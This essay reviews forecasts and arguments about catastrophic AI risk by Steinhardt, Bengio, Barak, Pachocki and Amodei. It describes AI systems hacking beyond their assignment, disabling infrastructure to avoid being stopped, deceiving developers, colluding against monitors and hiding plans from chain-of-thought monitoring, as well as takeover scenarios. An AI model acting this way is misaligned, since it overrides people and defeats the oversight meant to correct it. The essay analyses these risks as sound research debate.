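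Steinhardt predicted sophisticated hacking attacks on many targets in parallel. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed its own model Astra as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that this version attacked simulated targets outside its assignment and completed the attack in 29.2% of runs. The July attack on Hugging Face was real and involved hundreds of agents, but they had one main target. None of this evidence directly compares the models with the best human hackers.

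Better hacking also doesn't necessarily lead to more successful hacks. Several readers told Steinhardt that defenders would have the same AI and could find and fix the holes first, perhaps until important software had none left. Others replied that many people never update their software, and that some products can't be updated. One suggested that attackers would benefit first and defenders later, once companies routinely had AI check their code.

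Model speed is hard to judge. According to a reader's figures, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after release, six times the rate Steinhardt used for humans, but later produced only about 1,200. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so a model can produce words much faster than a person and still take longer to finish a job.

Steinhardt was more cautious about autonomy, guessing that GPT2030 would work for several human days before it needed a reset or guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

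| Forecast for 2030 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than most mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems | Very probably true early, though not on his exact test |
| Superhuman coding | Partly true; the tests can't settle it |
| Superhuman hacking | Strong ability shown; no direct comparison with experts |
| Five times human working speed | Can't be judged from words per minute |
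| Several human days without guidance | Not yet |
| Enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work | Can't be judged without companies' private figures |
| A general model that can assemble a model Ferrari (40% chance) | Open until 2030 |

A critic who posts as xuan had found the superhuman predictions highly implausible. Experiments suggested that transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn shortcuts instead of general procedures, and xuan doubted that more data or computing power would fix this. The results in mathematics count heavily against xuan's forecast, but they don't show that scale alone was enough, because companies also changed how they train models. Another reader had thought the 2030 date was too late, arguing that AI would speed up AI research.

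### Four stories

The June forecast hardly mentions misalignment, as a reader complained. In November, Steinhardt imagined in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* how a somewhat stronger system, GPT2030++, could cause a catastrophe. GPT2030++ also plans and makes decisions as well as a person, and his median date for it was 2035. Most of the stories involve what he calls an unwanted drive, a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes the world towards a result people don't want.

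In the first story, developers train a model to look things up, and a user leaves it collecting facts about physics for several weeks. Its tendency to collect information overwhelms its safety training, so it breaks into other computers to collect faster. It then predicts that people will try to stop it, and attacks power grids and communications to prevent that.

The second story begins with ordinary business competition. Companies let AI systems make more of their decisions and train them to be as ruthless as the law allows, until one system decides to eliminate its competitors. It sells cheap household robots to hundreds of millions of people and later uses them as an army.

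In the third story, a government uses AI for a cyberattack on a single target. The AI makes smaller copies of itself to run on captured machines, and the copying damages the instruction to attack only that target in some of them. Those copies spread fastest, and people permanently lose the use of their computers and phones.

In the fourth story, terrorists steal a model that understands biology better than any person and recruit a few trained biologists. After two years they have a virus deadlier than any natural one and threaten to release it.

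For each story, Steinhardt gives a probability of between 3% and 20% that "something like it" is possible. A catastrophe would also require a system to try it and succeed. If a story has a 10% chance of being possible, a 25% chance of being tried if it is possible, and a 50% chance of succeeding if it is tried, the probability of catastrophe is 1.25%. Steinhardt doesn't estimate how likely a system is to try or to succeed, so readers can't calculate his total risk from the stories.

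Steinhardt considers competition and the cyberattack the most plausible, followed by the search for information and then the virus. The experts he consulted made him more sceptical of some details. Two biologists leaned towards thinking the virus story was infeasible as written, partly because the virus's makers couldn't test designs on people. They thought other routes could more plausibly lead to a virus that killed 1–10% of humanity. Computer engineers told him that running a large model on hijacked home computers would waste about 99.9% of their capacity. Examining such difficulties moderately lowered his estimate of catastrophic risk.

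Steinhardt's third story fills the gap in Bengio's argument about evolution, because its virus copies itself and people can't select the obedient versions.

His readers mostly criticized the first story. One asked how a single user could change a model that serves a hundred million people and, if that were possible, why thousands of others wouldn't cause the same disaster at once. Another thought it contradictory that the model keeps collecting information because it continues its own past pattern, yet invents entirely new ways to collect it. The attack on Hugging Face makes the opening of the story more believable, since agents there broke into a company's computers largely to get information. But they had no plan to disable a country's infrastructure, a step the story depends on.

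A third reader doubted that any single agent could threaten the world. They thought it more likely that people would willingly hand over economic power to many AI systems, and that these systems would turn it into political power. This is close to Steinhardt's second story without the robot army, and it is more plausible because every specific detail makes a story less likely. Barak's later scenarios on Windows on Theory partly avoid this problem because he groups them into broad, overlapping families.

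### Counting past catastrophes

Steinhardt knew that stories are a poor way to estimate probabilities. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023), published in December, starts instead from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before.

Steinhardt used Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour to find 85 events that had each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen killed at least 1% within a decade. Eleven of those have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. He found that the chance of a catastrophe is roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it kills, so one that kills 10% of humanity should have a probability of about 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

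The 0.2% figure rests on far fewer events than the eleven behind the 2%. At that rate, only about one such catastrophe would be expected since 1500. A commenter on the website MetaFilter, in *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023), called it a little silly to extrapolate from essentially two epidemics, about 500 and 1,500 years ago. Another complained that Steinhardt had made up his own definition of a catastrophe and doubted that the analysis would survive peer review. The definition is less of a problem than the commenter suggests, because any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary and Steinhardt states his clearly.

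The best objection on MetaFilter is to Steinhardt's argument that inventing new technology can't by itself raise the risk much. He reasons that people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale, but he classifies events by their immediate cause, such as war or famine. Readers pointed out that catastrophes since the mid-19th century may owe a great deal to the industrial revolution. Railways, for example, let colonial governments move troops into a starving region and food out of it. Steinhardt's data do show many more catastrophes between 1850 and 1950. He suspects that this is because records improved, and his statistical tests for a constant rate stop at 1900. If the readers are right, his method excludes technology's main contribution to catastrophes.

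Even a perfect list would have this difficulty with new dangers. A list compiled in 1944 would have included no deaths from nuclear weapons, but that would not have shown that nuclear war was impossible. A long record can help limit estimates of the risk from old dangers, though not from a machine nobody has built yet. Snyder-Beattie (2019) uses archaeological and fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction. If nature had posed a one-in-10,000 risk every year, humanity's chance of surviving its first 200,000 years would have been about one in 500 million.

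Steinhardt therefore also asks what past disasters had in common. He looks at extinctions of other species, including the loss of about 34% of mammals between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% at the normal rate. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because they starve when it becomes scarce. Humans could eat something else, coordinate their hunting and move almost anywhere. He concludes that the most dangerous things either start at a global scale or can reach it by copying themselves or coordinating. AI can copy itself, and developers can probably train it to coordinate in much larger groups than people can.

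This is a sensible way to decide what to worry about, but it doesn't provide a number. Steinhardt's count gives a rate of zero if AI is grouped with earlier technologies, but the rate is alarming if AI is grouped with newly arrived, highly capable species. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combines several comparisons, including the share of species that die out when a more capable one appears, but has to weight them partly by intuition.

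Steinhardt's own figure for AI also comes from judgement. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and promises to justify this in his next post. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* (Steinhardt, 2023) lists that post as the one that would "put everything together" in an estimate up to 2050. The post doesn't appear among those shared on his LessWrong account, jsteinhardt, up to March 2025.

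## Essays of 2026 by researchers at AI companies

In 2026, three researchers at AI companies published essays about how AI could go badly wrong. Boaz Barak, who works at both OpenAI and Harvard, published his on Windows on Theory on 13 July. Jakub Pachocki published his on OpenAI's website on 6 September and signed it as the company's chief scientist. Because it appeared there, it isn't strictly a personal essay, and OpenAI presumably approved it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, posted his on his personal site on 12 September.

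### Barak's five ways to fail

Barak asks readers of the blog Windows on Theory to imagine that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in most fields, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He sorts the possible causes into five overlapping groups and gives his opinion of each, but no probabilities.

| Family | What happens | Barak's view |
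|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | People use AI for a huge cyberattack or for weapons such as engineered viruses | Expects AI to help defenders more in computer security; less sure about biology |
| Loss of control | AI disempowers people or harms them on a mass scale | Can't rule it out, but thinks it has become less likely |
| Concentration of power | A few people take over a democracy, through wealth or through government | Doubts the first while democracy lasts; considers the second a very real concern |
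| Geopolitical shift | Authoritarian countries gain power over democracies | Wants the US and its allies to keep their lead |
| "Hot mess" | Many smaller failures add up | His guess, if things do go badly |

A measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies would keep them from terrorists, but it would also help a government that wanted to spy on its opponents. Barak would keep restrictions narrow and tie them to specific, measurable risks.

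He is optimistic about computer security because AI could make code almost free. Companies neglect security partly because programmers who fix bugs aren't adding features, and with cheaper code they wouldn't have to choose. An AI agent could also do the work of the security staff that small hospitals can't afford. He expects that developers won't always be able to keep dangerous advice about biological weapons from attackers, because open models keep improving. He therefore sees chatbots' refusals as a way to delay attackers while people develop better vaccines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

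Barak thinks that building AI with a good enough character to refuse would-be dictators won't stop them. An AI doing one classified task can't read the news afterwards and realise that it is part of a coup, and he doesn't want software deciding when to leak state secrets. He would rather give oversight bodies and journalists strong AI systems to monitor the government. He also thinks voters would not tolerate an economy that left most of them permanently poor. A commenter replied that governments often defy what most voters want, and that a company with early access to AGI could tailor its lobbying to each member of Congress. Barak answered that defying voters is much harder when they feel the harm in their daily lives. That may be true of lost wages, but people can live under mass surveillance for years without noticing it.

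### A gradual takeover or a sudden one

Barak compares two well-known stories of AI takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an AI called Sable develops the goal of escaping. It manipulates its own training, copies itself out of the company and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. In the scenario *AI 2027*, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next, until one generation deceives its developers and makes its successor even more misaligned.

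He finds the second story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden leap in ability and its AI systems work inside plausible companies and security agencies. He also expects people to see warning signs if events are heading that way. One commenter agreed that the second story was more realistic but thought it was basically what would happen.

Barak is optimistic mainly because current models mostly don't pursue secret plans of their own, a condition he calls bounded misalignment. A developer can therefore have one copy of a model watch another. In the comments, Barak wrote that a professor would be reckless to let one twin supervise the other's exam, but that companies do the equivalent with AI all the time. He argued that this works because the copies have no shared agenda.

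More monitors should then catch more failures. If five monitors each miss a fifth of bad actions and make their mistakes independently, only one bad action in 3,125 will get past all five. If they collude, the extra four add nothing. Even without colluding, five copies of one model may overlook the same trick for the same reason, so the true miss rate would probably lie between one in 3,125 and one in five.

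A commenter also questioned how Barak distinguishes hostile behaviour from a mistake. The paperclip machine stays very close to its task of making paperclips, yet it overpowers the people who built it. In the commenter's view, an AI may turn against people whenever its goals differ slightly from theirs, it has an opportunity to gain, and no trained rule stops it. Today's models seldom get the opportunity. Barak replied that he was interested in whether models can monitor one another. He said his assessment could change if models started to pursue the same long-term goal whatever job they were doing, or if companies replaced many separate copies with a single system that sees everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July cooperated on a large scale, but none of them had the job of monitoring the others, so the attack doesn't directly refute his view.

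Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, no single cause will be to blame. He calls this a "hot mess", a phrase Sohl-Dickstein used for a disordered mind rather than a disordered world. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to national security and the companies' own research. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Each step is believable. But Barak describes this family of scenarios as both "none of the above" and "all of the above", and a category that broad would probably rank as the most likely whatever the truth about the others.

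In July, Barak called himself an optimist and thought things would more likely than not go well. By December he sounded less confident. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, summarises a later post in which Barak hopes AI monitoring can keep people in control but expects people to lose control quickly on the current path. Barak's solution requires a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

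### Pachocki's internal results

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) is mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. He strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed until this happens, and he thinks systems will increasingly drive their own development within a few years.

He bases this on "internal results" that he doesn't describe, and on OpenAI's experience since about 2017 that more computing power produces better AI. That experience is relevant, but it mostly shows people improving AI with bigger computers, and it doesn't show how well AI can replace those people.

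At about the same time, OpenAI claimed that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This figure doesn't measure how useful the agents' work is. If it were as useful as the researchers' work, OpenAI would have the output of a research staff four times as large, but the agents still needed human help in more than half of the longer tasks they completed. Experiments also take computing time, however many agents there are.

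Pachocki is much more specific about safety. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what someone asked) from value alignment (whether it holds principles that carry over to unfamiliar situations). Developers can reward a model for good behaviour, but training covers only some of the situations it will meet. He notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack followed a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things they had learned. Developers can also build on the well-behaved characters a model has picked up from its training text, but if they then train it hard on very difficult goals, it may learn to justify abandoning its principles.

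Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how values carry over, so OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. If developers reward only the result, training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI hid this reasoning from users of its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

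Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

This is a serious problem for Barak, his colleague at OpenAI. Barak needs honest monitors, but even a perfectly honest one can't report a plan that isn't in the text.

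Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns about self-improvement but thinks the company has to work towards it to remain at the frontier. OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. He says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has given that a lower priority. In *An Alien Mind*, a reply that praises Pachocki's warning, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as evidence that companies can choose which abilities to develop.

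Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Even so, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until auditors, governments or international bodies can enforce shared safety standards. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but he doesn't say what result would make this necessary, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept the promise.

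### Amodei's argument for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI companies must slow down for two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because it is helping to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That period ends in September 2027, but the prediction is about what agents could do, so it wouldn't be refuted if no such attack happened by then.

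He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access an employee has. They check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
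3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei also wants companies to set voluntary standards while legislators work on laws. He supports continuing to keep advanced chips from China and doing more to prevent the theft of models.

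He doesn't want to stop training, and he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when Bengio signed the letter asking for a pause. He writes that trying to make the models of that time safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

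Amodei is right that researchers have better models to study now, but his argument covers only one use of the time a slowdown would provide. He says a slowdown would also give the public longer to debate how to use AI, and one in 2023 would have done the same. Barak is more doubtful about this benefit. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears their response to AI may also be slow.

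The Chinese part of the plan is the hardest to carry out. If Chinese companies are less than a year behind, a two-year slowdown in America works only if China joins it or can't catch up. Amodei asks for both China's cooperation and export controls, and each makes the other harder to get. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

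### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Academic essayists mostly argue from published work, so readers can check their arguments. For example, anyone can find the gap in Bengio's claim that a rogue AI is only a matter of time. Pachocki's forecast draws on internal results that nobody outside OpenAI can examine, and it has much less support without them. Bengio also relied partly on a poll he never published, but his case doesn't need it.

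The company writers also have more at stake. The forecast that AI will soon build better AI is a warning, but investors might also like to hear it. Customers and regulators won't be reassured that OpenAI's main method of monitoring is getting worse, or that, as Amodei admits, Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe. Readers therefore have better reason to believe these admissions than the forecasts. Pachocki also promotes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just launched, by calling it significantly better aligned than its predecessor.

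Barak isn't speaking for OpenAI, but his opposition to broad limits on access suits a company whose chatbot nearly a billion people use. He still has good reasons for supporting wide access. He thinks reserving the best AI for a chosen few would be highly unequal, and that public use brings independent scrutiny.

Academics also have interests, though usually smaller ones. Bengio's nonprofit had raised $35 million, while Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

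The two groups also make different recommendations. Bengio would ban powerful autonomous AI unless its developers could prove it safe, whereas Pachocki wants to build an agent and have it help with alignment. Barak would keep a verified pause as an option, but none of the three company writers asks his employer to stop.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

Critics had suspected Amodei's motives before September. Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers also read as "a positioning statement". When he called for a slowdown, Anthropic had confidentially filed draft paperwork to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is worried but notes that he isn't worried enough to delay going public. Karpf argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Amodei compares his evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks,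 but Karpf replies that those supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, goes further by calling the slowdown proposal "precalculatedly abortive" in the title of his essay, meaning that its failure was planned. Goertzel (2026) also lists self-deception among the themes of *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*. Self-deception is a different charge from lying and is harder to test, because a person who deceives himself will sound sincere.

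A slowdown could also benefit the companies that ask for it. Barak points out that a pause might protect the current leaders from competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the countries that already had the bomb.

The best reply to the critics is that both executives ask for limits that would cost their companies money. Pachocki wants safety standards that developers must meet before they continue. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slow the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law would override state rules. A company that only wanted light regulation would probably support preemption.

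However, a company risks little by asking for a limit that nobody is likely to impose. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after the September essay. A company also loses less under a shared limit than by stopping alone, and Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

An action is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that merely wanted good publicity would be unlikely to take it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that sincerity and publicity are equally likely explanations, and makes these guesses about how each kind of company would behave:

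| Action | Chance if sincere | Chance if seeking publicity | Reader's belief in sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits outside evaluators | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Delays the share sale | 30% | 2% | 94% |
| Goes ahead with the share sale | 70% | 98% | 42% |

With these guesses, a delay would have been strong evidence of sincerity, but going ahead is only weak evidence against it, because a company that sincerely feared its rivals were less careful might still want the money to compete with them. Karpf's observation is therefore better evidence for his argument that the industry needs outside control than for bad faith.

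### What the companies did

Amodei says that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This fulfils the one promise it could keep without others' cooperation. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily and hopes to formalise them. Until it does, the company can presumably abandon them when they become inconvenient, the weakness Karpf identified.

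Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy behind that record. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a successful company's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, its competitors copy both those practices and its speed.

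OpenAI's record around the time of Pachocki's essay is also mixed. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede ‘cautela extrema’ com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that the company announced in August that it had slowed the training of some of its most advanced systems to strengthen safety. OpenAI made that sacrifice before Pachocki called for slowdowns. But Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three days before the essay, in which Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to monitor such models was declining.

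OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed Amodei's call and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would do little about Amodei's first worry, because AI improves its successors inside the companies. It would also bring about one stage of Barak's example, in which the strongest models serve only national security and the companies' own research.

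The apparent agreement between Altman and Amodei did not end the rivalry between their companies. In December Mowshowitz discussed an Axios report that top AI executives were criticising a view supposedly common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. He thought the criticism came largely from OpenAI. The companies could now use safety against each other, which gives them reason to publicise a competitor's dangers and play down their own.

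Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could eventually check claims that readers can't, such as whether AI is speeding up research as much as Pachocki and Amodei say. This would help readers only if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's permission, but OpenAI set the terms of the investigation into the Hugging Face attack.

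## Why these researchers published on their own sites

Bengio, Sohl-Dickstein and Steinhardt had all published peer-reviewed papers before they wrote about catastrophic AI risk, so they knew how to get a paper accepted at a conference. Bengio and Sohl-Dickstein have explained why they keep blogs, and neither mentions avoiding peer review. Other possible reasons have to be inferred from what conferences would accept and how long publication took.

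### What the authors say

Bengio started his blog on 10 February 2020, about three years before he began warning about rogue AI. In the opening post, *first words*, he explains that he wanted somewhere "more permanent and easier to find" than social media, where his comments soon dropped out of sight. He planned to write about research and society. Most of the post is about climate change, and he asks conferences to let people present papers remotely so that fewer researchers have to fly. When he compares humanity to children playing with nuclear bombs, he is talking about technology in general.

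When Bengio changed his mind about AI in 2023, he already had a blog and was used to writing there about whatever worried him. Habit probably explains much of the choice to publish there.

He said he wrote the FAQ to clarify the arguments for himself, and then thought that sharing them might open up the discussion. Referees would probably have asked what was new in it, which is a fair question about a conference paper, but the FAQ sets out a familiar dispute and doesn't need to be new.

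Sohl-Dickstein uses his blog for ideas that he thinks may be important but are too odd or unfinished for a paper, and he asks readers for their thoughts. The blog also lets him show a result before explaining it. *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) describes training the same small network many times with different settings, such as how much it changes at each step. The boundary between settings that worked and settings that failed was a fractal, with intricate detail at every scale. He shows the pictures first, then explains why one might have expected this. In an academic paper, he remarks, he would have put the explanation first and written as if he had known the result all along. He also wrote a short technical paper about the fractals.

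His essay on incoherence also benefited from this freedom. It included a survey in which fourteen acquaintances sorted lists of animals and companies, which referees would have found easy to criticize. On his blog he could call the survey a pilot, publish it with its weaknesses and leave the better experiment for later.

Steinhardt's and Barak's motives are less clear. Steinhardt criticised the refereed literature long before he wrote about GPT2030. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), which he wrote with Zachary Lipton, suggests that flaws in machine learning papers may come from the field's rapid growth, a shortage of reviewers, and rewards for attracting attention and citations. It also argues that papers should be clearer because students, journalists and policymakers now read them. Its remedy is to write better papers, though someone with those opinions might well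 prefer a blog. Barak writes that the opinions in his essay are his own, and readers may find that easier to believe on a site that OpenAI doesn't run.

### Bengio's complaint about conferences

In his second post, *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Bengio criticises the conference system. He sat on the NeurIPS advisory board and the ICLR board at the time. His research group faced a deadline roughly every two months, and students sometimes asked him for a project they could finish before the next one. Researchers whose papers were rejected sent them to another conference, hoping new referees would accept them.

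He proposed that authors should first submit to a journal with a fast turnaround. Conferences would then choose from the papers the journal had accepted. Authors would have a reason to keep improving a paper instead of sending in half-finished work, and referees could comment on each paper more than once.

Bengio was complaining about haste, and he wanted more review than conferences provide. His own behaviour in 2023 was slightly at odds with this, since he published four long posts on AI risk in 14 weeks, with comments from friends but no referees. The gap in the May post's argument about timing is the kind of mistake he had blamed on deadlines.

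In his August 2023 essay, Bengio comes closest to explaining why his usual venues didn't suit the subject. Controlled experiments can't settle the dispute, and neither can mathematical models of how research, technology and politics will develop, so he reasons more like a social scientist.

Bengio offers this as an account of how to reason about the risk, not as a reason to use a blog. It helps explain why he didn't send the essays to a machine learning conference, but not why he skipped peer review altogether, since social scientists have refereed journals too.

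### What a conference could accept in 2023

In the spring of 2023, a long argument about a possible catastrophe had no obvious place at the main machine learning conferences. ICML and NeurIPS had no separate track for position papers. ICML's main track emphasised original research and new results, and Bengio's post on rogue AI contained no experiment or proof.

ICLR had run a track for blog posts since 2022, but its *Call For Blogposts* for 2024 was still limited to posts about work that a leading venue had already published. Bengio's essay on four routes to a rogue AI would not have qualified, although a post explaining an accepted paper on safe reinforcement learning would have.

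In autumn 2023, ICML organisers Kolter, Heller and colleagues wrote in *ICML 2024* that many of the field's most important discussions were happening outside traditional technical papers, and they announced a track for papers that argue for a viewpoint. They ran one of the largest machine learning conferences, so their view is good evidence that the field had lacked a venue for such papers. Bengio's post on rogue AI was already seven months old when Wagstaff (2023) publicised the track on 20 December in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*.

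ICML's call for position papers listed the concerns of the AI safety community as a possible topic. Papers could be at most eight pages and had to follow the usual anonymity rules. Referees had to judge whether a paper stated a clear position, supported it and was likely to start a useful discussion, even if they disagreed with it. ICML expected to accept about the same share of position papers as of ordinary ones. According to ICML (2024), the conference included 75 position papers, and the acceptance rate for the main track was 27.5%.

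NeurIPS opened its own track in 2025 and was far more selective. Engelhardt and Gorman rejected 140 of the 657 submissions before review, according to their *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (2025). Some had an argument that was hard to follow or a title that didn't reflect it, and others mainly urged people to use the authors' own technical method. After withdrawals, 496 papers remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40, or about 8% of those and 6% of all submissions. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

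The acceptance rate was low partly because the organisers wanted to give a few papers a lot of publicity, and they admitted that some papers with high scores were rejected. A rejection from that track was therefore weak evidence that an argument was unsound.

ICLR also widened its blog track, and by 2025 it was inviting posts on new perspectives and on AI's effects on society, so a version of Bengio's essay might have been eligible. The posts accepted by ICLR (2026) are still mostly technical. One surveys misalignment in current models. Another, which was itself refereed, makes the sort of correction people expect from a paper's referees. It checks the code behind a paper on language models learning to mislead people, which ICLR had published the year before, and reports that major bugs may account for much of the paper's evidence.

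The lack of a suitable track largely explains why the 2023 essays appeared on personal sites, but not why Bengio used his blog again in July 2024, when ICML presented its first position papers, or why Barak used a blog in 2026.

### Speed, and a preprint that would have been as fast

Bengio published his 2023 posts on 7 May, 22 May, 24 June and 12 August, about two, five and seven weeks apart. A conference couldn't have published them at that pace. The table gives the times for three conference tracks that opened later or became broader.

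| Track | Submission deadline | Time to decision | Time to publication or conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML position papers, 2024 | 1 February 2024 | 13 weeks | 24 weeks |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 17 weeks planned, but the organisers missed the date | More than six months |
| ICLR blog posts, 2026 | 7 December 2025 | 11 weeks | 20 weeks |

Bengio would have presented his post on rogue AI 14 months after he published it if he had saved it for the first ICML position track. Even the short wait at ICLR is longer than any gap between his 2023 posts. Delays can make the wait much worse. NeurIPS's *What's Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025) promised decisions on 18 September, but NeurIPS (2026) reported that around 35% of the track's reviewers had been unresponsive and that some authors had missed the deadlines for sending rejected papers elsewhere.

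But speed explains only why Bengio didn't wait for a conference. He could have uploaded a preprint within days. The Decoder reports that arXiv never officially accepted position papers, but that its moderators used to let them in at their discretion. In the May post, Bengio cited *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a preprint that argues for a view much as he does.

The intended audience better explains the choice of a blog over a preprint. Bengio invited everyone to try the poll in his FAQ, though he especially wanted people with relevant expertise, and he published his opening post in both French and English. A general reader is more likely to finish a list of questions and answers than a paper with an abstract and numbered references. Still, this is an inference from how he wrote. He doesn't say he chose the blog to reach the public, and only other researchers would be likely to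 ask many of the questions in the FAQ.

arXiv, where researchers usually post papers before peer review, has since restricted position papers in computer science. In October 2025, *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that the computer science section would consider a position paper only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted it. According to The Decoder, the moderators wanted relief from the large number of AI-generated papers, and the change does not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology.

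Conferences also receive submissions that appear to contain AI-written text. NeurIPS (2026) reports that an AI-text detector flagged every passage in 273 of the 969 submissions to its second position track, or 28.2%. This does not mean that AI wrote every word of them.

The new rule can't explain why essays from 2023 or 2024 appeared on personal sites, but it makes a blog more attractive for an essay like Barak's, which appeared in July 2026. To post it in arXiv's computer science section as a position paper, he would first have had to get it accepted by a crowded conference track or a journal.

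### Length, revision and hostile referees

Bengio's essays are long, but there is no sign that length was the deciding reason he published on his own site. The preamble and first seven answers of the FAQ take up roughly 3,500 words, and there are 16 more answers, so the whole text would probably not have fitted into ICML's eight pages. He could, however, have cut or divided it.

The evidence is clearer that the essayists valued being able to revise. Bengio added a question to the FAQ after publication and rewrote a passage on surveillance in the post on rogue AI. Final versions of ICML 2024 papers, by contrast, were due by 29 May. In his early post on publishing, Bengio had complained that researchers often move on after a paper is accepted without fixing it properly. On his own site, he could keep fixing his work, though readers can't easily see what he changed. Researchers can also replace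 a preprint on arXiv, which keeps the earlier versions available.

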